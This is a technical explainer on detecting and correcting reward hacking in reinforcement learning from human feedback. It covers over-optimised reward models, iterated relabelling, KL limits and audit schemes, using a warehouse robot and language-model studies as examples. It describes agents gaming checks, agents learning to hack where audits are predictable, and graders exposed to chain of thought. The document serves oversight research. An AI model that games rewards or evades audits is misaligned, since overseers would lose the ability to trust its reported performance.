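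Adding the feedback to the environment's reward helped DQN in the maze when feedback was immediate. With delays the benefit disappeared, presumably because the agent credited many verdicts to the wrong move. Rarer feedback slowed all the methods, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER went on learning from the environment's reward and did better than the other methods in both worlds. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to find its way through a real maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. The car learned even though the software confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time, but this was a demonstration with no comparison group.

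DQN-TAMER's resilience depends on the environment's reward being correct, and in the warehouse that reward comes from the scanner. The weight on human feedback falls to 5% of its starting value after about 30,000 steps, so if a fetch takes 100 steps, evaluators have almost no influence after 300 fetches. From then on the robot would learn mainly from the scanner's reward, with little human feedback to correct it when goods are crushed, which the scanner can't detect. Fading out human feedback makes sense only when people are helping the agent find a reward that is already correct.

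### How often a drifting quantity needs measuring

Even with accurate estimates, a policy can drift away from the behaviour that people judged. Control engineers have an exact result for a related problem. A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, by combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) asked how many measurements a wireless network can lose before the filter fails.

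Suppose the error grows by a factor *a* at each step without a measurement, and each measurement arrives with probability λ. The squared error then grows by *a*² per missed step, while the chance of *k* misses in a row is (1 − λ) to the power *k*. Gaps of *k* steps therefore add to the average squared error roughly in proportion to [a²(1 − λ)] to the power *k*. The sum over all gaps is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is less than 1, which means

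λ > 1 − 1/a²

If the error grows by 10% per step, *a* is 1.1 and more than 17% of the measurements must arrive. In a simulation with 25% growth, where the critical rate is 36%, Sinopoli and colleagues found that the error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. The formula is exact for a single quantity. When several quantities interact, the formula for the fastest-growing one gives only a lower limit on the true threshold. Park and Sahai's *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* shows that randomly varying the measurement times of a continuous physical system makes the threshold depend only on the fastest-growing quantity.

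The threshold also depends on the measure of error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) proved that the average absolute error of a single quantity stays finite whenever λ exceeds 1 − 1/a, a weaker requirement.

| Growth in error per step | Rate needed for a finite average squared error | Rate needed for a finite average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
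| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 36% | 20% |

At 10% growth and an arrival rate of 12%, the average error is finite but the average squared error is infinite, because squaring gives more weight to rare, very long gaps. With some other ways of averaging uncertainty, Censi found no critical rate.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the warehouse company's 6% judgement rate would be enough for an error that grew by up to 3.1% per fetch. But the formula is only an analogy for a learning agent. It assumes that the error grows by a constant factor, while a reward model's error may stay the same for thousands of fetches and then jump when the robot discovers a new way to throw boxes. A verdict on one fetch also corrects the reward model only for similar fetches, whereas a measurement in the theorem corrects the filter's estimate of the tracked quantity.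 Finally, the robot's losses are limited because at worst it crushes every box, so their average can't become infinite and there need not be a sharp threshold.

The biggest difference is that a company can slow or stop its agent's learning, but nobody can stop a vehicle's position from changing while measurements are missing. For small growth rates, the critical rate in the formula is about twice the growth per step. If the same relation held for a robot, a policy that changed half as fast would need about half as many checks.

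Regular measurements also prevent very long gaps. If a single quantity is measured every 17 steps without fail, its error stays bounded whatever the growth factor, because it has only 17 steps in which to grow. If the company instead gives each fetch a 6% chance of being judged, there is a 4.5% chance that the next 50 fetches will all go unjudged. It can prevent this by requiring a judgement after a set number of unjudged fetches.

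More frequent feedback can also make up for a less accurate model. Römer, Brunke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Data All That Matters?*, simulated a small drone whose controller used a model of the drone's motion learned from data. With 800 data points, the controller took a measurement and adjusted the motors 18 times a second. With 400 data points, it performed equally well at 24 times a second. More data also cut the minimum feedback frequency needed to guarantee stability by up to two-thirds.

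By analogy, a robot with a good reward model should be able to go longer between checks. But the trade-off is different, because the drone uses almost no resources to take sensor readings, while the company must draw both labels and checks from the same 600 judgements.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model has been over-optimised when training keeps raising its scores although the behaviour has stopped improving or is getting worse. This can happen even if the model's errors are random. Suppose 100 ways of placing a box are all worth 0.5, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.75 on average, but the placement that receives it is still worth 0.5.

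The robot performs worse when the model is least accurate about bad behaviour. Suppose 90 familiar placements are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates of them are off by about 0.05. Ten odd throws are each worth 0.3, but the model's estimates of them are off by about 0.3 because evaluators have judged few of them. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.62 among the placements and about 0.76 among the throws, so training will usually select a throw.

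Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace over-optimisation to this change in behaviour. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will fit them best on the behaviour in its training data. Once the policy behaves differently, a different fit would be better, and even unlimited labels on the original behaviour would not produce it.

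Labelling the new behaviour would help, but Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to get more out of the old labels first. After a set number of policy updates, they retrain the reward model and multiply the weight of each old comparison by

(chance that the current policy produces both answers) / (chance that the original policy did)

If the current language model is three times as likely as the original to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, that comparison gets a weight of 1.5. If it is a tenth as likely to write each answer, the weight is 0.01. The weighting gives more influence to old labels on answers the current model is still likely to write, much as choosing recent clips keeps new labels relevant to current behaviour. They report better results than standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, where a large reward model was used in place of people.

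The correction puts most of the weight on fewer labels. Suppose 540 of the company's 600 labels get a weight of 0.1 and 60 get a weight of 5. Together they are equivalent to about 83 equally weighted labels, by a standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Taking the square root of each weight raises this to about 263 but corrects only part of the shift. Weighting also cannot help with a throw that appears in none of the old recordings.

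### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

The more direct remedy is to collect new labels on the new behaviour, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds with language models:

1. The current policy, a small model with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
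2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chooses the better answer in each pair. It plays the part of the human evaluators, and its scores also serve as the measure of true quality.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, learns from these choices.
4. The policy trains against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

Nearly every variant ran eight times with different random seeds. After one round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and eventually became negative. After four rounds, the variants that restarted the policy each round kept positive true scores even at that distance.

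Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than training it on only the latest 1,000 or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds. All three variants collected the same number of labels, so training on every label took more computing but no extra labelling. Hu and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons of old behaviour made results worse. That doesn't conflict with this finding, because the old labels here had already been collected, and the behaviour they describe was current when the evaluator judged it.

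Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller models, averaging their scores or parameters worked less well than pooling the labels. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or using the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

The choice of starting policy mattered most for recovery, and restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming so uniform after long training that it rarely produces a better one to learn from. When rounds started from a blend of old and new policies, results improved steadily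 on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong did not recover.

Most variants gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The study used small models and an evaluator that never got tired or changed its standards, so gains could fade at a different point with people.

Restarting is also easier for a language model than for a robot. If the warehouse company restarted its robot after each of ten sessions, the robot would have only about 1,000 fetches to relearn the task each time. A less wasteful option would be to save a copy of the policy at every session and, if something goes wrong, return to the last copy whose fetches evaluators approved.

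### Limiting how far the policy moves

The most common safeguard during a round is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the labelled behaviour. The agent then maximises

(reward model's score) − β × log[(chance of this behaviour now) / (chance under the reference policy)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty and the score balance exactly, a one-point lead in score multiplies the ratio of one behaviour's probability to another's by exp(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

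In the study by Wolf and colleagues β was only 0.0001, so a policy with a divergence of 200, about where the first-round policies collapsed, received a penalty of only 0.02 points. Their results therefore show what happens when the policy is almost unconstrained. A strong penalty can also prevent useful changes, as Ye and colleagues found when it kept a language model from unlearning the flaws in its training examples. The company can also end a round when the divergence reaches a hard limit. If it resets the reference policy every round, small permitted changes can add up to a large one, so it should also track the distance from the original policy.

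The limit should be tighter if the reward model's scores keep rising but evaluators' verdicts don't improve. Averages can hide this, because the policy exploits the reward model's errors at the top of the scale. The company could have evaluators judge the 30 recent fetches with the highest scores and 30 recent fetches chosen at random. If the top 30 are all good and evaluators are wrong 15% of the time, they should approve about 85% of them. An approval rate of 60% would be nearly four standard errors lower and would suggest that the robot is exploiting the reward model's errors. If evaluators approve the top fetches but not the random ones, the robot probably just has more to learn.

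### Replaying labels and relabelling experience

Replay means keeping old labels in the reward model's training data when new ones arrive, which guards against forgetting. If the company trained only on the latest session, in which the robot threw nothing, the model could lose what it had learned about throws, and the robot might start throwing again. The company can detect forgetting by holding back some labelled pairs from each earlier session. If the model's accuracy on those pairs falls after an update, the company should replay more old labels. If evaluators now judge repeated clips differently, the old labels record an outdated standard, and the company should reduce their weight or ask evaluators to judge some of the old clips again.

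Many algorithms store the agent's past behaviour with the reward it earned at the time, and keep training on it. Suppose the robot has stored 5,000 fetches when a session reveals that the reward model overrated throws. The updated model scores new fetches correctly, but the stored throws keep their old, high rewards. After another 1,000 fetches, 83% of the store would still carry scores from the faulty model. Relabelling fixes this by running the new model over the whole store, which requires no new human labels. PEBBLE does this whenever its reward model changes. If the robot keeps choosing actions that the current reward model scores low, outdated rewards may be the cause.

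If estimated values jump after each verdict and sink in between, the software is probably either counting missing verdicts as zero or dividing by very small probabilities in its correction. Replay and relabelling will not help. The company should check how its software records missing verdicts, use smaller learning steps, and raise the probability of judging the actions that evaluators see least.

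### Pausing

The company can also freeze the policy until more judgements arrive. The robot can keep fetching boxes in the meantime, and evaluators then judge the same policy that will resume training. Suppose the evaluators are away for a two-day weekend and the robot makes 50 fetches an hour. If training continued, the policy would keep changing over 2,400 fetches, almost a quarter of the run. Freezing it would delay learning from those fetches until Monday, but the robot could store them for later training.

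Pausing training makes sense when the policy reaches its limit before the next session, when requests wait so long that verdicts describe behaviour the robot no longer shows, or when a session shows that the reward model no longer predicts evaluators' verdicts. The time between sessions determines how often these problems occur. A pause can't repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model. If evaluators reject the fetches that score highest, the company should return to an earlier saved policy and retrain the reward model on both old and new labels before resuming training.

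## Audits that correct the reward during training

When an automatic check supplies the reward, the company has no reward model to retrain. The warehouse scanner will keep giving the robot a point for every box that arrives, crushed or not. The company can instead audit some of the fetches that the scanner passed and change the reward for any hacks it finds before the learning algorithm uses that reward. Whether this works depends on which of those fetches the company audits and what reward it substitutes.

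### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record alone can't reveal hacks. Suppose two companies train identical robots with identical random numbers, but one ships books and the other ships eggs, and neither log records what is in the boxes. The movements that leave the books intact crush some of the eggs. Both scanners register every box, so the learning algorithms make the same updates, the robots make the same movements on the next fetch, and the logs stay identical to the end. An alarm that depends only on the log therefore goes off in both warehouses or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

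Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which answers are hacks. The paper compares two cases in which the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. The record is the same in both, so a monitor gives an accepted answer the same label in both and is wrong in one of them. If a change to training based on the record alone reduces hacks and spares correct answers in one case, it does the opposite in the other, so no such remedy can be guaranteed to work.

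This applies to the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference is *K*, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(K/2). At a divergence of 0.02, it can be up to 10 percentage points higher or lower. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, so it no longer restricts the probability.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but some monitors can still be useful. A person or AI judge that knows what the task requires has information that the check's verdicts don't contain. For example, a person can recognise a crushed box, and an AI judge can follow a piece of code. An audit supplies such information directly.

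### When hacks spread

Let *p* be the probability that the check accepts an answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Suppose the scanner's pass rate rises from 80% to 90%. If the share of crushed boxes among those passes rises from 10% to 15%, intact deliveries rise from 72% to 76.5% of fetches. If that share instead rises to 25%, intact deliveries fall to 67.5%, even though the pass rate rises by the same amount.

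*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the condition under which *q* grows when training follows the exact gradient of the check's reward. For each group of answers, take the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. Call it *C* for correct answers, *H* for hacks and *R* for rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

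(H − C) · (C − R) + q × |H − C|² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It is negative when learning to do the task properly leads the policy away from the hack. The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q* because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself once it is common enough.

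In a small artificial problem, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, so the hacked share should grow at first if it starts above 25%. With a starting share of 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell while acceptance kept rising, and at 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. When the researchers changed only the rejected answers, so that the first term started at −3, correctness did not decline in a run that started at 30%.

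A company can't calculate either term without knowing which answers are hacks. Still, the formula is a reason to start auditing while hacks are rare.

### Correcting the update

The paper's remedy, projected audit correction, leaves the check's reward alone and changes the training update:

1. Audit some of the accepted answers.
2. Use the hacks among them to calculate the direction that most reduces the probability of hacks.
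3. Remove the part of that direction that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance.
4. Multiply what remains by a constant, λ, and add it to the ordinary update.

Correct answers and hacks depend on many of the same parameters, so suppressing hacks can also suppress correct answers. The third step prevents this. Because the correction doesn't affect how much acceptance grows, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. This is exactly true only when the steps are very small and the check never rejects correct answers.

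The correction must also outweigh the check's reward, which keeps pushing the policy towards hacks. If audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share is at most D/(4λκ) plus a term that decays exponentially. *D* is an upper bound on the pressure towards hacks, and κ is the strength of the correction per unit of λ, so doubling λ halves D/(4λκ).

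When only some outputs are audited, the method divides each audited hack's contribution to the correction by the probability of auditing it. This makes the correction's direction right on average, but the correction from a single batch can still be in the wrong direction.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests the correction by training a language model with half a billion parameters to rewrite sequences of digits. The check examined only part of each answer, and the prompts contained an incorrect hint that would pass the check. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

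Li and colleagues could not reproduce this success on a model with 3 billion parameters. The original method ruined the policy in one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. With the adapted method, 65% of answers were hacks by the end of training, compared with 15% without the projection in the third step. They point out that the method still rewards every hack, and that the projection stops the correction from directly opposing the reward. This was one run of an adapted method, but it suggests changing the reward itself.

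### Scoring answers against each other

Both papers train their language models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of several answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

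In one of Li and colleagues' two tasks, an answer earns a reward of 3.5 if it passes the basic check and 0.5 if it fails. The table gives the advantages in a group of 16 answers.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

An uncaught hack earns 3.5 regardless of how many other answers in its group pass, but training reinforces it three times as strongly when four answers pass as when twelve do. An audit that finds a hack is therefore worth more when few answers in the group pass.

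Giving a caught hack the reward for failing doesn't teach the policy to avoid hacks if every other answer in the group also fails. Suppose four of the 16 answers are hacks, the other twelve fail, and audits catch all four hacks. All 16 answers then earn the failure reward of 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, training still reinforces hacks in groups that nobody audited.

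Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty. If *a* is the reward for passing and *b* the reward for failing, a caught hack gets

2b − a

Here that is −2.5, as far below the failure reward as 3.5 is above it. The hacks' advantages change from +1.68 to −1.68 and the failures' from −0.56 to +0.56, so the group now discourages hacking exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the penalty less important. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, any penalty below 0.5 produces practically the same advantage, −1.68. In groups that include correct answers, the size of the penalty affects the advantages. A single run with a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

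### Auditing low-pass groups first

These two ideas lead to the audit rule that Li and colleagues recommend:

1. Set the budget as a fraction of all the answers in the batch that pass the cheap check.
2. Sort the groups by their number of passes, fewest first.
3. Audit every pass in each group, in that order, until the next group doesn't fit in the budget.
4. Audit that group with a probability that makes the expected cost equal the budget.
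5. Give each caught hack the reflected penalty and train on the whole batch.

They prove that this rule minimises the expected reinforcement of hacks in a single update, among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. This assumption can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where nearly everything passes.

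Experiments tested the rule on two tasks. In LeetCode, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems, and some answers exploited the routine check so that it accepted code that failed the problem's real tests, which served as the audit. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles, and the audit compared its solution with the original puzzle. Every run started with a hacking rate of about a quarter and lasted 40 training steps.

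The next table gives the LeetCode results for the reflected penalty and a budget of one-third of the passes. The hacking rates are for the last ten steps. Each audit rule had three runs, and the version without audits had one.

| Audit rule | Answers that were hacks | Audits used |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Random single answers | 46–56% | about 2,650 on average |
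| No audits | 53% | 0 |

Low-pass auditing removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps, while random auditing worked little better than no auditing. Low-pass auditing also used about half as many audits, because its budget depends on the number of passes, which falls as hacks disappear. On new problems, models trained with random-group audits hacked 49% to 62% of the time, compared with 0.3% or less for models trained with low-pass audits.

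The two groups of models solved about the same number of new LeetCode problems, so the improvement was in honesty rather than skill. In one Countdown-Code run, however, low-pass auditing led to 5.3 percentage points more correct answers on new problems than random-group auditing.

The reflected penalty was essential. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but gave caught hacks only the failure reward, 46% of answers late in training were hacks, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups. The reflected penalty reduced this to 0.04% under the same selection rule. Even when they audited every pass, the failure reward resulted in hacking rates of 1% to 21% across three runs, while the reflected penalty eliminated hacking.

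An audit budget of 10% of the passes was too small. In two runs, 40% and 45% of answers late in training were still hacks, because the corrections in the audited groups did not outweigh the reinforcement of hacks elsewhere. With a 20% budget, hacking fell to 0.1% and 0.3%. Multiplying the effect of each audited group by 3.1 made the 10% budget work too, but in only one run.

Starting late also made the problem harder. In a trial that began at step 120 of training instead of step 80, low-pass auditing with a 20% budget left late hacking at 31%. This fits the prediction that hacks become harder to remove as they become more common, but it is only one run.

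A LeetCode run produces 10,240 answers, close to the warehouse robot's 10,000 fetches. Low-pass auditing used about 1,350 audits with the one-third budget and about 850 with the 20% budget. The version with scaled corrections used about 450, so it is the only successful version that would fit within the company's 600 judgements. The company would also need to let the robot attempt the same fetch several times, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

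A test before training can help show whether an audit plan is strong enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts, identified every hack in the starting model's answers, and calculated whether their plan would reinforce or suppress hacks on average. The calculation correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded their prediction in advance. But the test needs many reliable labels. Labelling every pass in one sample from Countdown-Code took 5,250 audits, more than three times as many as a low-pass training run used.

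### Unbiased corrections and their noise

Low-pass auditing is biased because it does not correct hacks in high-pass groups. Auditing at random and dividing each change in reward by the probability of an audit removes this bias. This is inverse-probability weighting, the same correction used for unjudged fetches.

In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2, a failure 0.2, and the reflected penalty is −0.8. If each pass has a 28% chance of an audit, a caught hack must get

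1.2 − (1.2 + 0.8) / 0.28 = −5.94

A hack then earns 1.2 most of the time and −5.94 occasionally, which averages −0.8, the same as if an audit caught every hack.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation spoils this. Suppose a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and an audit catches one of the hacks. The caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, close to the lowest value possible in a group of eight. The large penalty also lowers the group's average, so the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 and training still reinforces them. In single Countdown-Code runs with inverse-probability weighting, the late hacking rate was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

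Without the division, inverse-probability weighting reduced late hacking to below 1% in three runs, but the trained models' solve rate on new puzzles was still 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits. It was 8 to 11.5 points lower with another unbiased method, which audits whole groups at random and scales up the change in their advantages.

Li and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the cause. First, they audited every pass. For a given batch, this gives the update that the scaled group method produces on average, without the random variation. The models came within about two points of those trained with low-pass auditing, which used 28% as many audits, so aiming for the full-audit update did little harm. Second, they kept the scaled group method but audited low-pass groups more often, which recovered 6.8 points in one run. They conclude that the loss came from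 the randomness of the corrections and the way the method allocated audits.

The LeetCode results neither confirm nor contradict this. On LeetCode, the scaled group method solved about as many new problems as low-pass auditing did, but accuracy hardly changed even when half the answers were hacks.

For training, then, a somewhat biased correction with little noise can be better than an unbiased but very noisy one. But when the company measures how often the robot fails, it needs to correct for the bias.

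### How often audits must catch a hack

A simple calculation, which does not come from Li and colleagues and ignores the scaling within groups, shows how likely a hack must be to get caught. If audits catch a hack with probability *m*, its expected reward with the LeetCode figures is

3.5 × (1 − m) − 2.5 × m = 3.5 − 6m

A failure earns 0.5, so hacking earns more on average than failing unless audits catch more than half of all hacks. If a caught hack received the failure reward instead of the penalty, audits would have to catch every hack. With a penalty of −11.5, catching more than 20% of hacks would be enough.

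This threshold matters for problems the model can't solve. If the model can solve the problem, an honest answer earns 3.5 every time, so any chance of a penalty makes the hack a worse choice. But some LeetCode answers both solved the problem and contained the trick, and the audit passed them because the code worked. With random-group audits, 84% to 95% of late answers contained the trick, while 36% to 52% were hacks.

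The calculation explains why random audits of a third of the passes failed. A hack still earned 1.5 on average, three times the reward for failing. The calculation also fits a run with a 10% budget and a penalty of −11.5, in which hacking fell to about 2%, rose to 10%, and reached 45% within ten more steps.

Low-pass auditing worked because it caught the hacks that training would have reinforced most, not because it caught most hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of low-pass audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of random-group audits. These rates imply that low-pass auditing caught roughly 40% to 45% of all hacks.

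With random audits, the warehouse company is far below the threshold. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 fetches pass the scanner and the company uses all 600 judgements to audit passes at random. If evaluators catch 80% of the crushed boxes they see, a crushed box has a 5.3% chance of being caught. With the same rewards for passing and failing, the penalty would have to be below about −53.

When only about 1% of boxes are crushed, evaluators with a 5% false-alarm rate flag about six intact boxes for every crushed box they flag. The company should therefore confirm each flag before imposing such a large penalty.

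### Targeted or unpredictable audits

Auditing low-pass groups first is a predictable rule, so an agent could in principle learn to hack the reward in groups that aren't audited. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes a system for managing personal AI agents that chooses its audits at random. Su's reason is that predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for an agent that games them, but the paper gives no proof or test of this claim. The paper is about agents already in use, and its mathematical model does not fully cover how an agent would adapt to the audits.

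The claim is plausible if the agent can recognise when an audit is coming. Suppose the company audits every fetch in the first hour of a shift and none afterwards, and the robot's camera shows a clock. Training could then make the robot careful only in the first hour, because later hacks wouldn't reduce its reward. The robot wouldn't need to reason about inspectors to learn this. It can't exploit even a regular schedule if nothing in its input distinguishes audited fetches from the others.

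Low-pass auditing falls between these cases. The number of other answers that will pass isn't available to a model as it writes, but the prompt is, so the model could learn to hack on the kinds of prompt where most answers pass. Something like this happened in the LeetCode runs with the failure reward. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the audited low-pass groups no longer contained more hacks than random groups. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed within ten steps, before it could spread. A predictable audit rule can work if it removes hacks quickly, but otherwise the model may learn to hack where the rule doesn't audit.

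An audit plan can be both targeted and unpredictable. In the run that recovered 6.8 points of accuracy, Li and colleagues audited low-pass groups more often but gave every group with a pass at least a 10% chance of an audit. Late hacking was 0.3%, and accuracy on new puzzles was 1.2 points lower than with low-pass auditing, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they chose the audit probabilities using the 5,250 labels from the earlier sample, which the run's label budget did not include.

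The warehouse company could similarly use most of its audits on fetches that few attempts pass, and the rest on a random sample of all passes.

It can also increase the chance of catching a hack by adding a different kind of check. Su gives the standard formula for independent checks, in which a hack goes undetected only if every check misses it. Two independent checks that each catch 30% of crushed boxes would together catch 51%, just over the threshold for a penalty of −2.5. They would catch fewer if they tend to miss the same boxes.

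### Human auditors in place of test suites

Li and colleagues used automatic tests that they could run on every answer, and assumed that the results were reliable. They warn that training would push a policy towards any blind spot in the audit, such as the underside of a box that evaluators see only from above.

Random mistakes also matter more in low-pass groups, which include the hardest problems. Suppose only one of 16 answers passes and it is correct. Its advantage is +3.75, the largest in the table. If an auditor mistakes it for a hack, the reflected penalty turns this into −3.75. With an error rate of 15%, its average advantage falls to 2.6, a loss of 30%. The model may also have few other correct answers to that problem to make up for the loss.

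Human auditors would also slow training down. The low-pass LeetCode runs needed about 34 audits per step on average. If each audit took a person two minutes, auditing would take more than an hour of work per step and 45 hours per run, compared with about two hours of computing. The company could audit in batches while training continued, but the policy's behaviour might then change before the corrections were applied.

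Li and colleagues used only short runs that began after hacking had appeared. They did not test whether hacking returns over longer training or in models with more than 4 billion parameters. Their main measures also missed a side effect. In one run that trained only on audited groups, hacking and correctness during training looked as good as with the recommended rule, but on new puzzles 34% of responses contained no answer, almost always because the model had reached the length limit. Auditors should therefore read some ordinary answers in full as well as check for known hacks.

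### What developers report

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it made its research environments more secure, tested them with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring to cover more activity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop training to improve oversight, but wider monitoring doesn't mean people read more training episodes.

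Another case involved a fault that auditors might not have noticed by reading individual episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some AI graders had seen models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) during training. The graders' scores influenced the reward, so training could have taught the models to write reasoning that earned higher scores, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting hacks.

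OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs with it. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought to the grader in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. An auditor who saw only the model's answer and its score would have had no reason to suspect this, because neither shows what the grader could see.

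Both cases concern automatic monitoring, so they don't show how much human review takes place during training. Outsiders would need to know how many accepted episodes people checked and how the developer chose those episodes to assess that.

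## Estimating the agent's true performance from a few audits

Audits that correct the reward can be somewhat biased and still help training. But an estimate of how often the robot crushes goods must be right on average and have a margin of error that the company can defend.

### How many audits a claim needs

Suppose evaluators audit 300 randomly chosen fetches and find no crushed goods. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* audits without a failure give an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. Using all 600 budgeted judgements for audits could lower the bound to 0.5%, but a bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 audits. One failure among 300 audits raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

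These figures assume perfect evaluators. If a failure counts only when two evaluators flag it, and each catches 80% of crushed goods, 300 audits with no confirmed failure give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate.

Success rates further from 0 or 100% take more audits to estimate with the same margin of error. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 250 random audits, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

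### Why targeted audits mislead

Suppose the company adds an AI judge that watches the station's camera recordings, and the judge passes 900 of the latest 1,000 fetches. Evaluators audit 100 randomly chosen passes and find that 10 were really failures. They also audit 50 of the 100 fails and find that 5 were really successes.

The audited sample contains 90 + 5 = 95 successes in 150 fetches, or 63%. This is far too low, because a third of the audited fetches are fails, compared with a tenth of all fetches. Weighting each group by its true size gives

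0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

Auditing more fetches in the same proportions would make the company more confident in the wrong figure of 63%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a plain average of selected audits can stay biased even with unlimited audits. The paper studies companies that compare versions of a service, such as a customer-support chatbot, by having an AI judge evaluate every case and people review some of them.

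### Correcting the cheap scores

A more general formula starts with the cheap score for every episode and uses the audits to correct it. Let *m* be an episode's cheap score, *Y* the auditor's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) and φ the probability of auditing that episode. *R* is 1 if an audit took place and 0 otherwise. Then

estimated success rate = average over all episodes of [m + (R/φ) × (Y − m)]

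In the example, φ is 1/9 for passes and 1/2 for fails, so each false pass counts nine times and each false fail twice. Correcting the judge's 900 passes gives 900 − 10 × 9 + 5 × 2 = 820, or 82% again.

The formula works because the judge's score, *m*, cancels out on average. An episode contributes *m* + (*Y* − *m*)/φ with probability φ and *m* otherwise, so its average contribution is *m* + (*Y* − *m*) = *Y*. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows that a bad judge therefore makes the estimate noisier but not biased. This requires that the judge's score for an episode not depend on that episode's own audit.

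The company also has to know φ for every episode, and φ can't be zero. If evaluators pick whichever episodes look interesting, φ is unknown, and so are the right weights. If some episodes have no chance of an audit, nothing corrects the judge's mistakes on them. In a worked example by Ameur and colleagues, a fifth of an agent's episodes were of a kind for which nobody had checked the judge. The data showed only that the success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. Assuming that the judge behaved the same way on the unchecked episodes gave an estimate of 43.1%, but the true rate was 52.5%.

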